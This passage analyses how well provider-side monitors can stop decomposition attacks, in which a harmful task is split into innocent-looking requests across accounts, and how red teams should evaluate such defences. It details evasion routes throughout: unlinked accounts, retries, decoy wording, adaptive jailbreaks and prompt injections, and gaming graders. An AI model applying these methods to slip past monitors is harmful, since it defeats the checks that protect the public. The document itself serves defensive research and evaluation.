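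Suppose a parent task needs pieces A, B and C, and three unlinked accounts each ask for one of them. The accounts could all belong to one attacker, or to three strangers who never communicate. If the requests have the same wording, order, timing and account details in both cases, the monitor receives the same input and makes the same decisions, provided any random numbers it uses are also the same. Allowing all three requests would let the attacker complete the task, but blocking one to stop him would also mean wronging a stranger in the other case. A more intelligent monitor would face the same choice, because its input doesn't show whether the accounts belong to the same person.

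The same argument applies to everything the provider can compute from the traffic. A draft answer, a suspicion score, a summary of past requests or a monitor retrained on the logs would be identical in both worlds. An output filter may still change what an answer contains, but it can't tell from the draft how the answer will be used.

To be safe in every world consistent with its traffic, a monitor must therefore block at least one request from each set that would complete a task. With hindsight, it could choose the smallest collection of blocks that does this. In real time it has to block more requests, because it can't predict which early block would break up several later sets. In one replay with 2,167 matched controls, a ledger with perfect recognition blocked 22.35 per cent of the controls, while the best choice in hindsight would have blocked 17.12 per cent.

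### The price of stopping a single attempt

The two-worlds argument shows that protection has a cost, and Sun and colleagues also calculate the lowest possible cost. They start with an attacker who fixes all his requests in advance and never retries. Their central assumption is that, among all the requests for a given piece, the monitor has no way to tell which one is the attacker's. They call this role exchangeability. The calculation has three steps:

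1. Suppose c honest users ask for the same piece as the attacker. If the monitor blocks the attacker's request with probability p, it blocks each honest one with probability p too, so it blocks cp matched controls on average.
2. To stop a task, the monitor has to block at least one of its pieces. The cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest honest users want. If d of them want it, stopping the task with probability r costs at least dr blocked controls.
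3. Let D be the sum of d over all the protected tasks. Stopping every task with probability r costs at least Dr blocked controls.

A monitor that blocks B matched controls on average can therefore stop every task with probability B/D at most. The lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

A simple monitor reaches this limit. It picks the cheapest piece of each task. Once per campaign, it randomly decides whether to block every request for those pieces, with probability B/D, or to block nothing. The formula is therefore exact under its assumptions, which also include that no two tasks share a piece.

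Sun and colleagues apply it to 91 tasks with 365 pieces in total. If each piece has one matched control, D is 91, and the monitor must block 91 of the 365 controls, or 24.93 per cent, to reduce the attacker's success to zero. The figure is close to a quarter because the average task has four pieces and the monitor must block one of them. With their full set of 11,393 controls, between 10 and 53 per piece, D is 1,998, so the monitor must block 17.54 per cent of the controls.

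By the formula, even an ideal monitor gives almost no protection at a false-alarm rate that customers would accept. If the provider may block 1 per cent of matched controls in the one-control example, B is 3.65 and attackers still succeed 96.0 per cent of the time. Refusing one request in a hundred at random would work almost as well, since a four-piece attack would get through with probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1 per cent. The ideal monitor is noticeably better only at higher false-alarm rates. At 10 per cent, attackers succeed about 60 per cent of the time against the ideal monitor and 66 per cent of the time against random refusal.

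### When regular customers help the monitor

Role exchangeability fails if honest users and attackers arrive in different ways. Suppose that a few established customers make nearly all the honest requests for a certain piece, while the attacker uses a new account. The monitor can then serve those customers and block newcomers who ask for that piece, so the only honest users it wrongly blocks are the few who are new. In the most favourable grouping that Sun and colleagues construct, this rule stops every one-attempt attack and wrongly blocks about 0.80 per cent of matched controls. If every honest user also arrives through a new and unlinked group, that share returns to 17.54 per cent.

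With the same tasks and the same requests, protection can thus require blocking few or many controls, depending only on how honest customers' requests are grouped. Sun and colleagues sampled groupings between the two extremes. In 800 random ones, with at most 1 per cent of controls blocked, the median attack success rate was 80 per cent, and nine tenths of the groupings had rates between 36 and 91 per cent. Under a coarser grouping rule, stopping every one-attempt attack required blocking a median of only 0.07 per cent of controls.

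Nobody outside the providers knows which grouping resembles real traffic. A provider could find out for its own service by checking how many honest requests for a sensitive piece come from customers with a long record. It would learn more about the value of a stateful defence from this than from another test on public data.

### What retries do to the price

Now suppose that everyone, honest or not, tries again after a block, up to R attempts per piece. To stop an attacker, the monitor has to block all R of his attempts at some piece, and it then does the same to honest users who want that piece. Let x be the probability that it stops a task, and let d now stand for the share of honest users who want the cheapest pieces. A share dx of honest users never get their answer, and each of them sends R blocked requests instead of one. The share of honest requests that the monitor blocks is therefore

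β = Rdx / (1 + (R − 1)dx).

Solving for x gives the lowest attack success rate for a false-alarm rate of β:

success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))).

The table uses this formula with β set to 1 per cent. In the hard case, honest users are indistinguishable from the attacker and d is 24.93 per cent, as in the one-control example. In the favourable case, established customers make most of the honest requests and d is about 0.80 per cent.

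| Attempts per piece | Attack success, hard case | Attack success, favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 92.1% |

Sun and colleagues report the favourable figures for two and sixteen attempts as 37.09 and 92.10 per cent. They conclude that retries remove the useful operating point. The conclusion depends, however, on what the cap counts. An honest newcomer who tries sixteen times adds sixteen blocked requests to the total, so a cap on blocked requests forces the monitor to give way more often. If the cap instead covers the share f of honest users who never get their answer, the formula becomes

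success = max(0, 1 − f/d),

in which the number of attempts doesn't appear. With f at 1 per cent, the hard case stays at 96 per cent and the favourable case stays at zero, however often the attacker retries. The monitor achieves this by always refusing newcomers who ask for the chosen pieces. The attacker's way round it is to stop being a newcomer, by running accounts long enough to look established, and that takes time and money.

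### Why occasional blocks do not hold

Most monitors don't refuse a piece every time. They block some attempts and allow others, depending on the wording or on what else is in memory. If the attacker's best approach to piece i passes with probability rᵢ, and his attempts are independent, then R attempts at each piece complete the task with probability

V = [1 − (1 − r₁)ᴿ] × [1 − (1 − r₂)ᴿ] × …,

with one bracket for each piece. Each bracket is the chance that at least one of R attempts passes.

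If an attack has four pieces, each with a pass probability of 0.3, then one attempt at each piece gives the attack a 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, chance of success. An evaluator who tested only single attempts would report an excellent defence. With five attempts per piece, each piece passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, and the attack's success rate is 48 per cent. With ten attempts it is 89 per cent. The success rate approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts per piece, R, grows, unless some piece has a pass probability of exactly zero.

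This monitor would also be intolerable for honest users, because if it can't tell the attacker's requests from matched controls, it blocks 70 per cent of the controls too.

The attacker also learns from blocks, but the defender doesn't, because the defender can't tell whether a block stopped an attack or a legitimate customer. The learning attacker in the previous section used Thompson sampling, a standard method that favours the options most likely to be best given the results so far. His median success rate across 3,072 simulated settings was 99.4 per cent, close to the 99.8 per cent of an attacker who knew all the pass probabilities in advance. Before the final test on new tasks, the learning attacker had seen 2,048 decisions on practice tasks. Gathering that many is easy if attempts are free, but harder if each one risks a verified identity.

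### Testing ten policies

To compare real monitors with the ideal one, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 synthetic programming tasks with unauthorised purposes. They used nine to develop their procedure and screened the other 491. Of these, 262 met the conditions for test tasks given earlier and had separately requested pieces that worked when combined. They kept the 91 that had at least ten matched controls for every piece. A program checked each piece and each finished task by running it, so the results don't depend on an AI judge's opinion of whether an answer is useful.

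Language models wrote the 11,393 matched controls by moving the attack's requests into innocent settings. A version counted as a control only if the service's answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the original request. For background traffic, Sun and colleagues collected 1.5 million ordinary requests from public sources, mostly WildChat.

They also designed the test so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising how they had written the attacks. Over 64 rounds, they kept the traffic fixed and varied which of the matching requests supplied the attacker's answer, so that each did so about equally often. This enforces role exchangeability.

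A policy passed only if it blocked no more than 1 per cent of matched controls and 0.5 per cent of background requests. Sun and colleagues fixed each policy's threshold using separate tasks, so some policies exceeded a limit in the final test. The table shows results for attackers with one attempt per piece. The main test covers 20 families of related tasks, and the second covers 11 families absent from every defence's training and calibration data.

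| Policy | Attack success, main test | Controls blocked | Attack success, unseen families | Controls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in single requests | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Guard model on single requests | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| Retrieval across all users | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
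| Cumulative history | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.73% |
| Language model with task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.04% |
| Ledger kept by a language model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Ledger with stored descriptions | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.56% |
| Ledger with exact answer key | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

In the main test, attackers succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time against every policy that kept to both caps. The policies that lowered this rate further blocked too many honest requests. On the unseen families, the cumulative monitor stopped nearly every attack, but only because it refused almost two thirds of the honest requests for the same pieces. Bad thresholds explain some of this, but not most of it. Even when Sun and colleagues used the results on those families to choose the thresholds, attackers succeeded 96 per cent of the time against the best policy within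 the 1 per cent cap.

The monitors could mostly detect requests for catalogued pieces, but they failed to distinguish an attacker's request for a piece from an honest user's. Five of the eight scoring methods ranked a random request for a piece above a random request from ordinary traffic at least 96.9 per cent of the time. But over 1,381 threshold settings on the unseen families, the median policy blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched controls.

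The last row of the table supports the same point. With perfect recognition, the ledger stopped every attack only by refusing more than a fifth of matched controls. When the same ledger kept a separate record for each linkable group, it refused no controls but failed to stop any attacker who used new groups.

Retries removed most of the remaining protection. On the unseen families, with about twelve matched controls for each attack request, every policy within the caps let through at least 99 per cent of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second. The monitors did better where few honest users wanted the same pieces. With one control per attack request, the cumulative monitor limited attackers to a success rate of 40 per cent with one attempt and 84 per cent with five.

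The largest drop in performance came in the favourable setting mentioned in the previous section, where a single retry defeated the ledger with stored descriptions. Sun and colleagues used this setting to confirm that their benchmark could detect a good defence. The word-pattern classifier failed in the same way, with attackers succeeding 8.75 per cent of the time with one attempt and about 99 per cent with two. Both defences probably did well at first because of how the test was built. Every matched control began with the same 162-character passage, which the original attack requests lacked, and the stored descriptions included those original requests. The retries came from the same pool of rewritten requests as the controls, so they had neither giveaway. The results show that rewording defeats a monitor that has memorised particular texts, but they are weaker evidence that one retry would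 defeat any monitor.

### Why designs that had looked useful failed

Three of the policies adapt designs that did well when their own researchers tested them: *TwinGate*'s retrieval system, the clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues, and the conversation monitor of Chen and colleagues, which became the cumulative monitor. The results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the tests had different requirements.

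The biggest difference is the benign traffic, which in *TwinGate*'s test included no matched controls. *TwinGate* used the same models to split the harmless and harmful tasks, so that style wouldn't reveal the attacks. But the harmful goals came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from general instruction sets, so the subjects still differed. An encoder can do well on such a test by learning which subjects are dangerous. Matched controls remove that advantage, because they include honest users who ask about the same subjects as the attackers and, as far as anyone can tell, for the same reasons.

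The clustering monitor had a similar advantage. Brown and colleagues used hacking exercises as attacks, and the solutions to these exercises are hidden strings in a recognisable format. Example transcripts in the paper's appendix contain such strings. A shared feature like this helps a monitor connect the pieces, but a real intrusion might not have one. Their test also had no equivalent of the cap on matched controls.

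The identity assumptions also differ. The conversation monitor is designed for attacks whose pieces all appear in one conversation. *TwinGate* points out that the monitor's dataset contains no unrelated single requests, so the monitor never had to find an attack among other people's traffic. Brown and colleagues allow for many accounts, but they write that clustering helps only when the pieces leave enough repeated, related evidence, which Sun and colleagues deliberately removed.

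Their retest was also harsher on these designs than the theory requires. Every policy with a language-model judge used a two-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the monitors in some of the original tests. The judge read only the first 400 characters of each request, which for nearly all the controls in the main test contained only introductory text and not the question. The adapted version of *TwinGate* read the first 64 tokens of requests that typically ran to more than 1,300. After Sun and colleagues fixed this, the system could recognise catalogued pieces to some extent, but it still had no setting that blocked anything within the caps. The clustering monitor originally read agents' whole transcripts, including their actions, but the adapted version read only requests. The zeros in the table therefore don't measure how the original systems would perform on a live service. The result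 for the exact ledger is more informative, because neither a small judge nor a cut-off request can explain it.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

Role exchangeability matters most. Sun and colleagues impose it by changing which request serves the attacker. Whether real attacks satisfy it is an open question, and many probably don't. The attacks in Brown and colleagues' test left enough traces for even a standard monitor to catch some of them. But an attacker can have his own model write both his real requests and decoys, and Sun and colleagues found that several filters rated text from the attacker's model as less suspicious than text from the service used to write most of the controls. A careful attacker can therefore remove some traces with little effort, though perhaps not all of them for every task.

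Faint traces don't help much if the monitor checks each request separately. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), a paper on backdoors split among cooperating AI agents, gives a bound for monitors that raise the alarm if any one piece looks suspicious. Let α be the false-alarm rate per piece, and let ε be the largest difference in the probability of any observation between an attack's piece and a benign one. With K pieces, the monitor catches the attack with probability at most K(α + ε). For six pieces, a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent and an ε of 1 per cent, it catches at most 9 per cent of attacks. If the errors are independent, it also wrongly flags about 3 per cent of benign six-piece jobs. The bound doesn't cover monitors that combine evidence across pieces before deciding, which is the reason to build stateful ones.

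The number of honest requests a monitor must block also depends on what honest users ask for. If they never ask for one of the pieces an attack needs, the monitor can block that piece without affecting them. The 91 tasks exclude this case, because each had at least ten controls for every piece, and language models wrote those controls. Real tasks may well include a piece that hardly any honest users want. Tasks may also share pieces, so that blocking one piece disrupts several tasks. When Sun and colleagues merged four fifths of the pieces across tasks, the share of controls that had to be blocked to stop every task fell from 17.54 to 13.41 per cent.

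The 1 per cent cap is also a choice. In one of their replays, matched controls made up only 0.061 per cent of benign traffic. Blocking a quarter of them, as the exact ledger did, would affect about 0.016 per cent of all benign requests. The overall rate hides the burden on people whose legitimate work needs those pieces, as the first section showed. But if the parent task could kill thousands of people, a provider might reasonably decide to impose that burden. The provider would still need to recognise the pieces far more accurately than any monitor in the table does.

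The experiments cover only synthetic programming tasks and DeepSeek's services as of 30 July 2026. The measured rates depend on the subject, unlike the theorems. The pieces of a biological task may be harder to disguise, or the answers harder to combine, than small functions that a program can test. Public data also don't show who shares answers with whom, so Sun and colleagues constructed the groupings and can't say how common each is.

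Finally, the defences did not change while the attacker learned. The product formula assumes that the service is in the same state for every attempt. A monitor that keeps a record of failed attempts breaks this assumption, which is why extra attempts barely helped in *TwinGate*'s own tests. If honest users who retry look the same as the attacker, the monitor becomes stricter with them too, so keeping a record doesn't by itself remove the trade-off. A provider that investigates its flags by hand is in a better position, because an investigator can find information that isn't in the traffic.

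### What escapes the result

The proofs apply to monitors that base their decisions only on the traffic and the provider's existing links between accounts. A defence can avoid the limits they establish by obtaining other information, making attempts costly or changing what the service releases.

Linking accounts more reliably addresses the problem most directly. If payment records, reputation or verified identity reliably show that six accounts belong to one person, a monitor can use a ledger to track that person and leave six strangers alone, much as Sun and colleagues' oracle does. Real links will be less complete than the oracle's. For example, checking two people's passports doesn't reveal that they are working together by sharing answers over a private channel.

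Costs, by contrast, limit R without giving the monitor any more information. In the example with four pieces and a pass probability of 0.3, an attacker held to two attempts per piece succeeds 7 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent with ten. The limit has to apply to the person rather than the account, since an attacker can restart the count with a new account. This is why the price of a new identity, worked out in the previous section, matters, though it makes little difference when nearly every attempt passes.

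A provider can also reserve some help for people authorised for a particular job, or give answers that serve the common honest purpose but supply less of what an attack needs. The proofs assume that a released answer contains the whole piece, so they don't cover partial answers. Partial answers also give honest users less, and an evaluator has to measure that loss separately because a count of blocked requests wouldn't include it.

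When an agent works inside the service, the provider may have evidence that no request contains, such as which systems the agent connected to and what it changed there. The provider can also run generated code in a closed environment and return only the results, which makes it harder for an attacker to combine the parts elsewhere. These measures help against operations that need the provider's tools, but they do little against an attacker who only wants a few text answers and does everything else on his own machine.

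## How can evaluators test for attacks stronger than their own?

Somebody has to attack a particular provider's monitor to find out how well it works, because a proof about ideal monitors doesn't show this. The test team may have four people and six weeks, while the attackers the provider worries about may have ten people and a year. If the team completes none of its parent tasks, the result alone can't show whether the defence is strong or the testers were weak.

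Successful attacks are easier to interpret than failed ones. If testers complete 40 per cent of the parent tasks, the defence stops at most 60 per cent of them against any attacker who can do the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, therefore treats the result of an attack as an upper bound on robustness. A better attack can lower the bound, but failed attacks don't prove that a defence will stop every attacker.

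### Why defences have to face adaptive attackers

The guide is for researchers who protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a program mislabel them. Researchers kept publishing defences that stopped the known attacks and then failed against simple variants. The guide's checklist includes stating who the attacker is, assuming the attacker knows how the defence works, and attacking the complete system. It also includes checks on the attack itself. For example, an attack that can change the picture without limit should eventually always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure is little evidence that the defence works.

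Evaluators can check a decomposition attack by running it with the defence switched off. It should complete most of the tasks, and more of them with more attempts and accounts. Evaluators can also plant a weakness in the defence without telling the testers, for instance by making the monitor ignore one kind of subtask. If the testers miss it, their failure to find other weaknesses is poor evidence that none exist.

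In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test against adaptive attackers, and circumvented all of them. For each defence, they looked for reasons it might fail, built an attack around the most promising one, and revised the attack as results came in. This takes judgement about the particular defence, so a ready-made attack program can't replace it. They concluded that the original tests had been too weak to support the claims, not that the techniques were worthless.

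*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in defences for language models. It tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI system will read). Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model let through as few as 1 per cent of a fixed set of known attacks, but more than 95 per cent of attacks adapted to them.

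None of the twelve defences was designed to stop decomposition attacks. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. A provider running a monitor against decomposition attacks can assume that a determined attacker will sometimes succeed, and usually needs to know how much effort that takes. The rule about adaptive attackers still applies, but the evaluator also has to record the effort each success required.

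The result of a safeguard test can depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested seven safeguards around small open models against attackers who knew the defence. One safeguard looks for improbable strings of words. At the same threshold, it blocked every request that carried a fixed, unnatural-looking suffix but none of 100 fluent requests that an attack program had optimised to get past it. The main model protected, Vicuna-7B, is old and easy to attack, so the percentages don't carry over to current services.

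### Making up for a smaller budget

A small team can save effort by giving its testers things that a real attacker would have to discover, buy or wait for, most obviously knowledge of the defence. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps against MELON, a defence that runs a model twice and compares its actions. An automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of MELON, and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Testing with and without this knowledge shows how much of the protection depends on secrecy and could be lost in a leak. But knowing the design doesn't give testers expertise in the subject of the parent task, or an idea that none of them would have had.

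Testers need fewer attempts when they can see logs and suspicion scores. An attacker who sees only whether a request passed may need dozens of tries to learn what a tester can read from a few scores. Logs and scores can't replace a check on what the attack achieved, because an automated tester may learn to raise its score without getting closer to the goal. In one of Nasr and colleagues' runs, the attack program got a high score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence.

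Resets let testers clear the monitor's memory instead of waiting for old evidence to expire, but they also erase the record of failed attempts that can make a stateful defence stricter. Testers can use resets while they look for a plan, but they should then run the finished plan from the beginning without resets, amid realistic traffic.

Free accounts also save money, and the evaluator can later add what an attacker would have paid for them to the estimated cost of the attack. But they are new, so they can't stand in for accounts with a year of normal use. Testers may also take risks with free accounts that an attacker would avoid if every ban meant losing a $500 identity.

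Testing each layer alone quickly shows which layers do nothing. Without any safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Five of the seven safeguards barely changed that rate, one lowered it to 65 per cent, and another, a guard model, lowered it to 3 per cent. For a decomposition defence, an evaluator might first give testers fifty unlinked accounts to test the monitor alone, then switch the monitor off and see whether testers can open fifty unlinked accounts themselves.

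Separate results don't show how the layers perform together, because they may fail on the same attacks. If two layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of requests, the share that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each let through 10 per cent would together let through 1 per cent if their failures were unrelated, 5.5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5, and 10 per cent if they always failed together. An attacker who faces the whole system can also look for requests that defeat all the layers at once. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the separate results into an estimate for the whole stack, the estimate was lower than the measured attack success rate in every comparison with enough data to tell. It also put false refusals at 60 per cent, when the real figure was 83 per cent. Evaluators therefore need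 to attack the assembled system too.

Strong AI models can do much of the routine work, and they can stand in for attackers who will soon have better open models. Whether they can replace skilled people is less certain. Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with a public competition on 29 test scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29, and the search did better than two of them. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

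Running more copies of the same model adds little variety. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack program several times with no safeguard in place, the runs tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. Once evaluators have run many copies of one tester, they may therefore find more attacks by adding a different kind of tester than by adding another copy.

Independent teams can supply this variety, and they have less reason to want the defence to pass. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For one version, testers in a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions. Experts outside the programme did find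 universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and, according to a footnote, "substantial effort". The bounty result therefore did not show that the system could withstand attacks from other testers.

Two teams that work separately can also help to estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses, the other finds six, and three are the same. The second team found three of the first team's eight, so it seems to find about three-eighths of all weaknesses. If its six are three-eighths of the total, there are about 16. The teams have found 11 between them, so about five remain. Ecologists use this method to count animals. The estimate is usually too low when some weaknesses are much harder to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. Even many outside teams cannot reproduce resources that none of them has, such as an intelligence service's stock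 of established identities.

### Success as a curve over the attacker's budget

An attack success rate applies only to the budget at which it was measured. Suppose defence A lets through 5 per cent of campaigns at ten attempts per piece and 8 per cent at a thousand, while defence B lets through 1 per cent at ten and 60 per cent at a thousand. B is better against a casual attacker but much worse against a persistent one. An evaluator who tested only ten attempts per piece would choose B. Plotting the share of parent tasks that attackers complete at each budget shows where each defence begins to fail.

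The curve needs separate axes for attempts, unlinked accounts and skilled hours, because more of one may not help an attacker without more of another. The invented results below are for a defence that keeps one record per account and bans an account after repeated blocks.

| Attempts per piece | 1 account | 6 unlinked accounts | 50 unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 35% | 48% |
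| 20 | 0% | 38% | 90% |

An evaluator who raised only the number of attempts would stay in the first column and conclude that more attempts don't help. Testing a few well-chosen combinations is enough to reveal such a pattern. Hours need their own axis because an expert may spend two days on a plan and then send six requests, which would look like almost no effort on the other two axes.

An evaluator can get most of the curve for attempts from one long run by recording how many attempts each campaign had used when it succeeded. The total must include campaigns that never succeed. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries to the first success for one pairing of model and defence, but that median covers only the 47 per cent of scenarios in which their search succeeded. In the rest, the defence held for all 800 queries, so the median alone makes it look weaker than it was.

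A curve that levels off doesn't prove that the defence will hold at higher budgets. Nasr and colleagues' automated search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, yet human testers broke every scenario in the comparison. The search was limited by its method rather than by the number of queries. When a curve flattens, an evaluator learns more by changing the tester than by running more attempts.

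### Why the stopping rule comes first

Before testing starts, the team should decide when it will stop, because otherwise the results influence the decision. Suppose a provider wants 300 failed campaigns in a row. After each successful campaign, it patches the system and restarts the count. If the true success rate is 1 per cent and the patches do nothing, any one series has a 4.9 per cent chance of reaching 300. With ten series, the chance that at least one reaches 300 is about 40 per cent. A report that described only the final series would make useless patches look effective.

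A stopping rule can end testing after a set number of campaigns, hours or dollars, whichever comes first. It also needs to restart the count whenever the defence is patched, because the patched system is a new system. For example, the red team that spent two months on the clustering monitor attacked successive versions, so no single version faced two months of attacks. The evaluator still reports the results for the old version after a patch.

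The plan can also state in advance how the team will interpret the results. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this in a protocol for testing programs that check an AI agent's actions from outside the model. The protocol specifies the targets, what the attacker knows and what the evaluator will measure, including how much useful work the agent can still do. It also defines what each outcome would mean. If the defences hold attack success near zero under a strong adaptive attack, that is evidence that they improve on older ones. If attack success rises sharply, their earlier scores did not measure security. A provider that has accepted such terms can't easily dismiss a bad result as an unfair test.

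### How much zero successes can show

Suppose testers run 300 independent campaigns and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99 per cent.

If 300 test campaigns all fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is 0.99 per cent, or roughly 3 divided by the number of campaigns. At that rate, attackers who run 100 campaigns have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is a worst case, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. But if one success would be a disaster, 300 failures are not very reassuring. To bring the worst case for 100 campaigns down to 5 per cent, testers would need about 5,840 campaigns without a success.

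The calculation also requires independent campaigns, and repeated attacks on the same task aren't independent. Some tasks are much harder than others, so an attack that fails once on a task will probably fail again. If testers run m campaigns on each task, and the results for the same task have correlation ρ, then n campaigns are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With the correlation of 0.62 that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured, three campaigns on each of 100 tasks are worth about 134 independent campaigns, and the upper bound rises to 2.2 per cent. Thirty campaigns on each of ten tasks are worth only about 16, and the bound rises to 17 per cent. The correlation may be different for a defence that attackers rarely beat, and a test without any successes can't measure it. New tasks are therefore a better use of testers' time than more runs on old ones.

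A count of zero successful attacks may also be wrong because the grader missed some. A human annotator reviewed 618 responses from Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, mostly ones on which the AI grader had been inconsistent or had declined to judge. The automated labels had identified only 69 per cent of the responses that the annotator considered harmful. If a grader missed 31 per cent of successes in general, the bound of 0.99 per cent would become 1.4 per cent. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the finished product where that is safe.

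The gap is larger when the real attacker uses a kind of attack that the testers didn't, because the bound applies only to the kind they sampled. Against Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack, the guard model let through 3 per cent of 300 attempts. An ordinary 95 per cent interval around that figure, which accounts only for chance variation within that kind of attack, runs from about 1 to 6 per cent. A second kind of attack succeeded 19 per cent of the time with one thirtieth of the search budget.

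### Can a small test predict a larger attack?

If testers can afford 1,000 attempts and the attacker can afford 100,000, the evaluator might try to extend the curve. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this. A model's replies vary from one try to the next, so a request that it usually refuses may occasionally work. They call the chance that a particular request works its elicitation probability. The more requests someone tries, the higher this probability tends to be for the best of them. If p is the elicitation probability of roughly the best among n requests, their method assumes that

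−log p = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the evaluator fits to the ten most successful requests in the small test.

For example, suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³), and the best of 1,000 works once in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk by a third for a tenfold increase in requests. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the best of 10,000 requests will work 4.6 per cent of the time and the best of 100,000 about 13 per cent, so a defence that looks safe in the small test could still fail against an attacker who can make more requests.

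The forecasts are useful but rough. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the best of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for this measure, 72 per cent were that accurate, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because low forecasts understate the risk. These tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. In three quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best request would work more than half the time.

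All the requests for a given substance came from one model that was given the same instruction repeatedly. Jones and colleagues note that they did not study attackers who adapt, or changes in the kind of request between the test and real use. In a decomposition attack, the method might predict the effect of many more rewordings of the same sub-requests, but it couldn't predict what happens when the attacker finds a different way to split the task.

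Evaluators cannot predict how well a new strategy will work by extrapolating from repeated attempts with an old one. If a defence keeps a separate ledger for each account, evaluators who test from a single account will predict failure even at a million attempts, but an attacker who spreads the pieces over six accounts succeeds immediately. The number of earlier failed attempts does not help evaluators predict whether an attacker will think of doing this.

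The method also requires evaluators to try each request repeatedly under the same conditions. With a stateful defence, they would have to restore a saved copy of the monitor before each try, which has the same drawback as a reset.

Extrapolation is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If the forecast shows that the attacker's budget is enough for a known strategy to work, the provider can act before anyone finds the working request. A favourable forecast covers only that strategy. To judge how likely a jump is, evaluators can log when testers find each new kind of attack. A team that was still finding new kinds in its last week would probably have found more with another month.

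### What red-team hours measure

Providers often describe a test by the hours people spent on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks. The tests ran for two months, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page. The testers received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's architecture, and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

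Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours by dividing the usage logs into fixed periods, counting the periods in which each tester was active, and adjusting the total using testers' own reports of their time. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though they warn that self-reports may inflate it. Their headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is below the bottom of the interval.

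A total also doesn't show how the hours were distributed. The 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each, but in the later tests, one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. If finding an attack takes one person 100 hours of accumulated understanding, testers who each stop after 26 hours may never find it, even though their combined hours are far greater. A professional attacker can keep working for the full 100 hours.

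We also can't tell from the hours what the testers were working on. In the highest-scoring reports, they had mostly exploited the marking scheme, for example with very long answers that gained marks through their length, so some of the hours went into defeating the grader. The system was also unusually strict, and would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Success against it is therefore weak evidence about a version that customers would accept. Sharma and colleagues built a less restrictive version, but no testers had attacked it directly.

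Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a break. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog in February 2025 that even a method that worked on only some of the questions would reveal worrying gaps. The objection matters more for decomposition attacks, because the attacker can use a different method for every piece. Each of the ten questions had at least four successful reports at the half-detail standard. A group that pooled its methods could have obtained partial answers to all ten, although Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their marks suggest.

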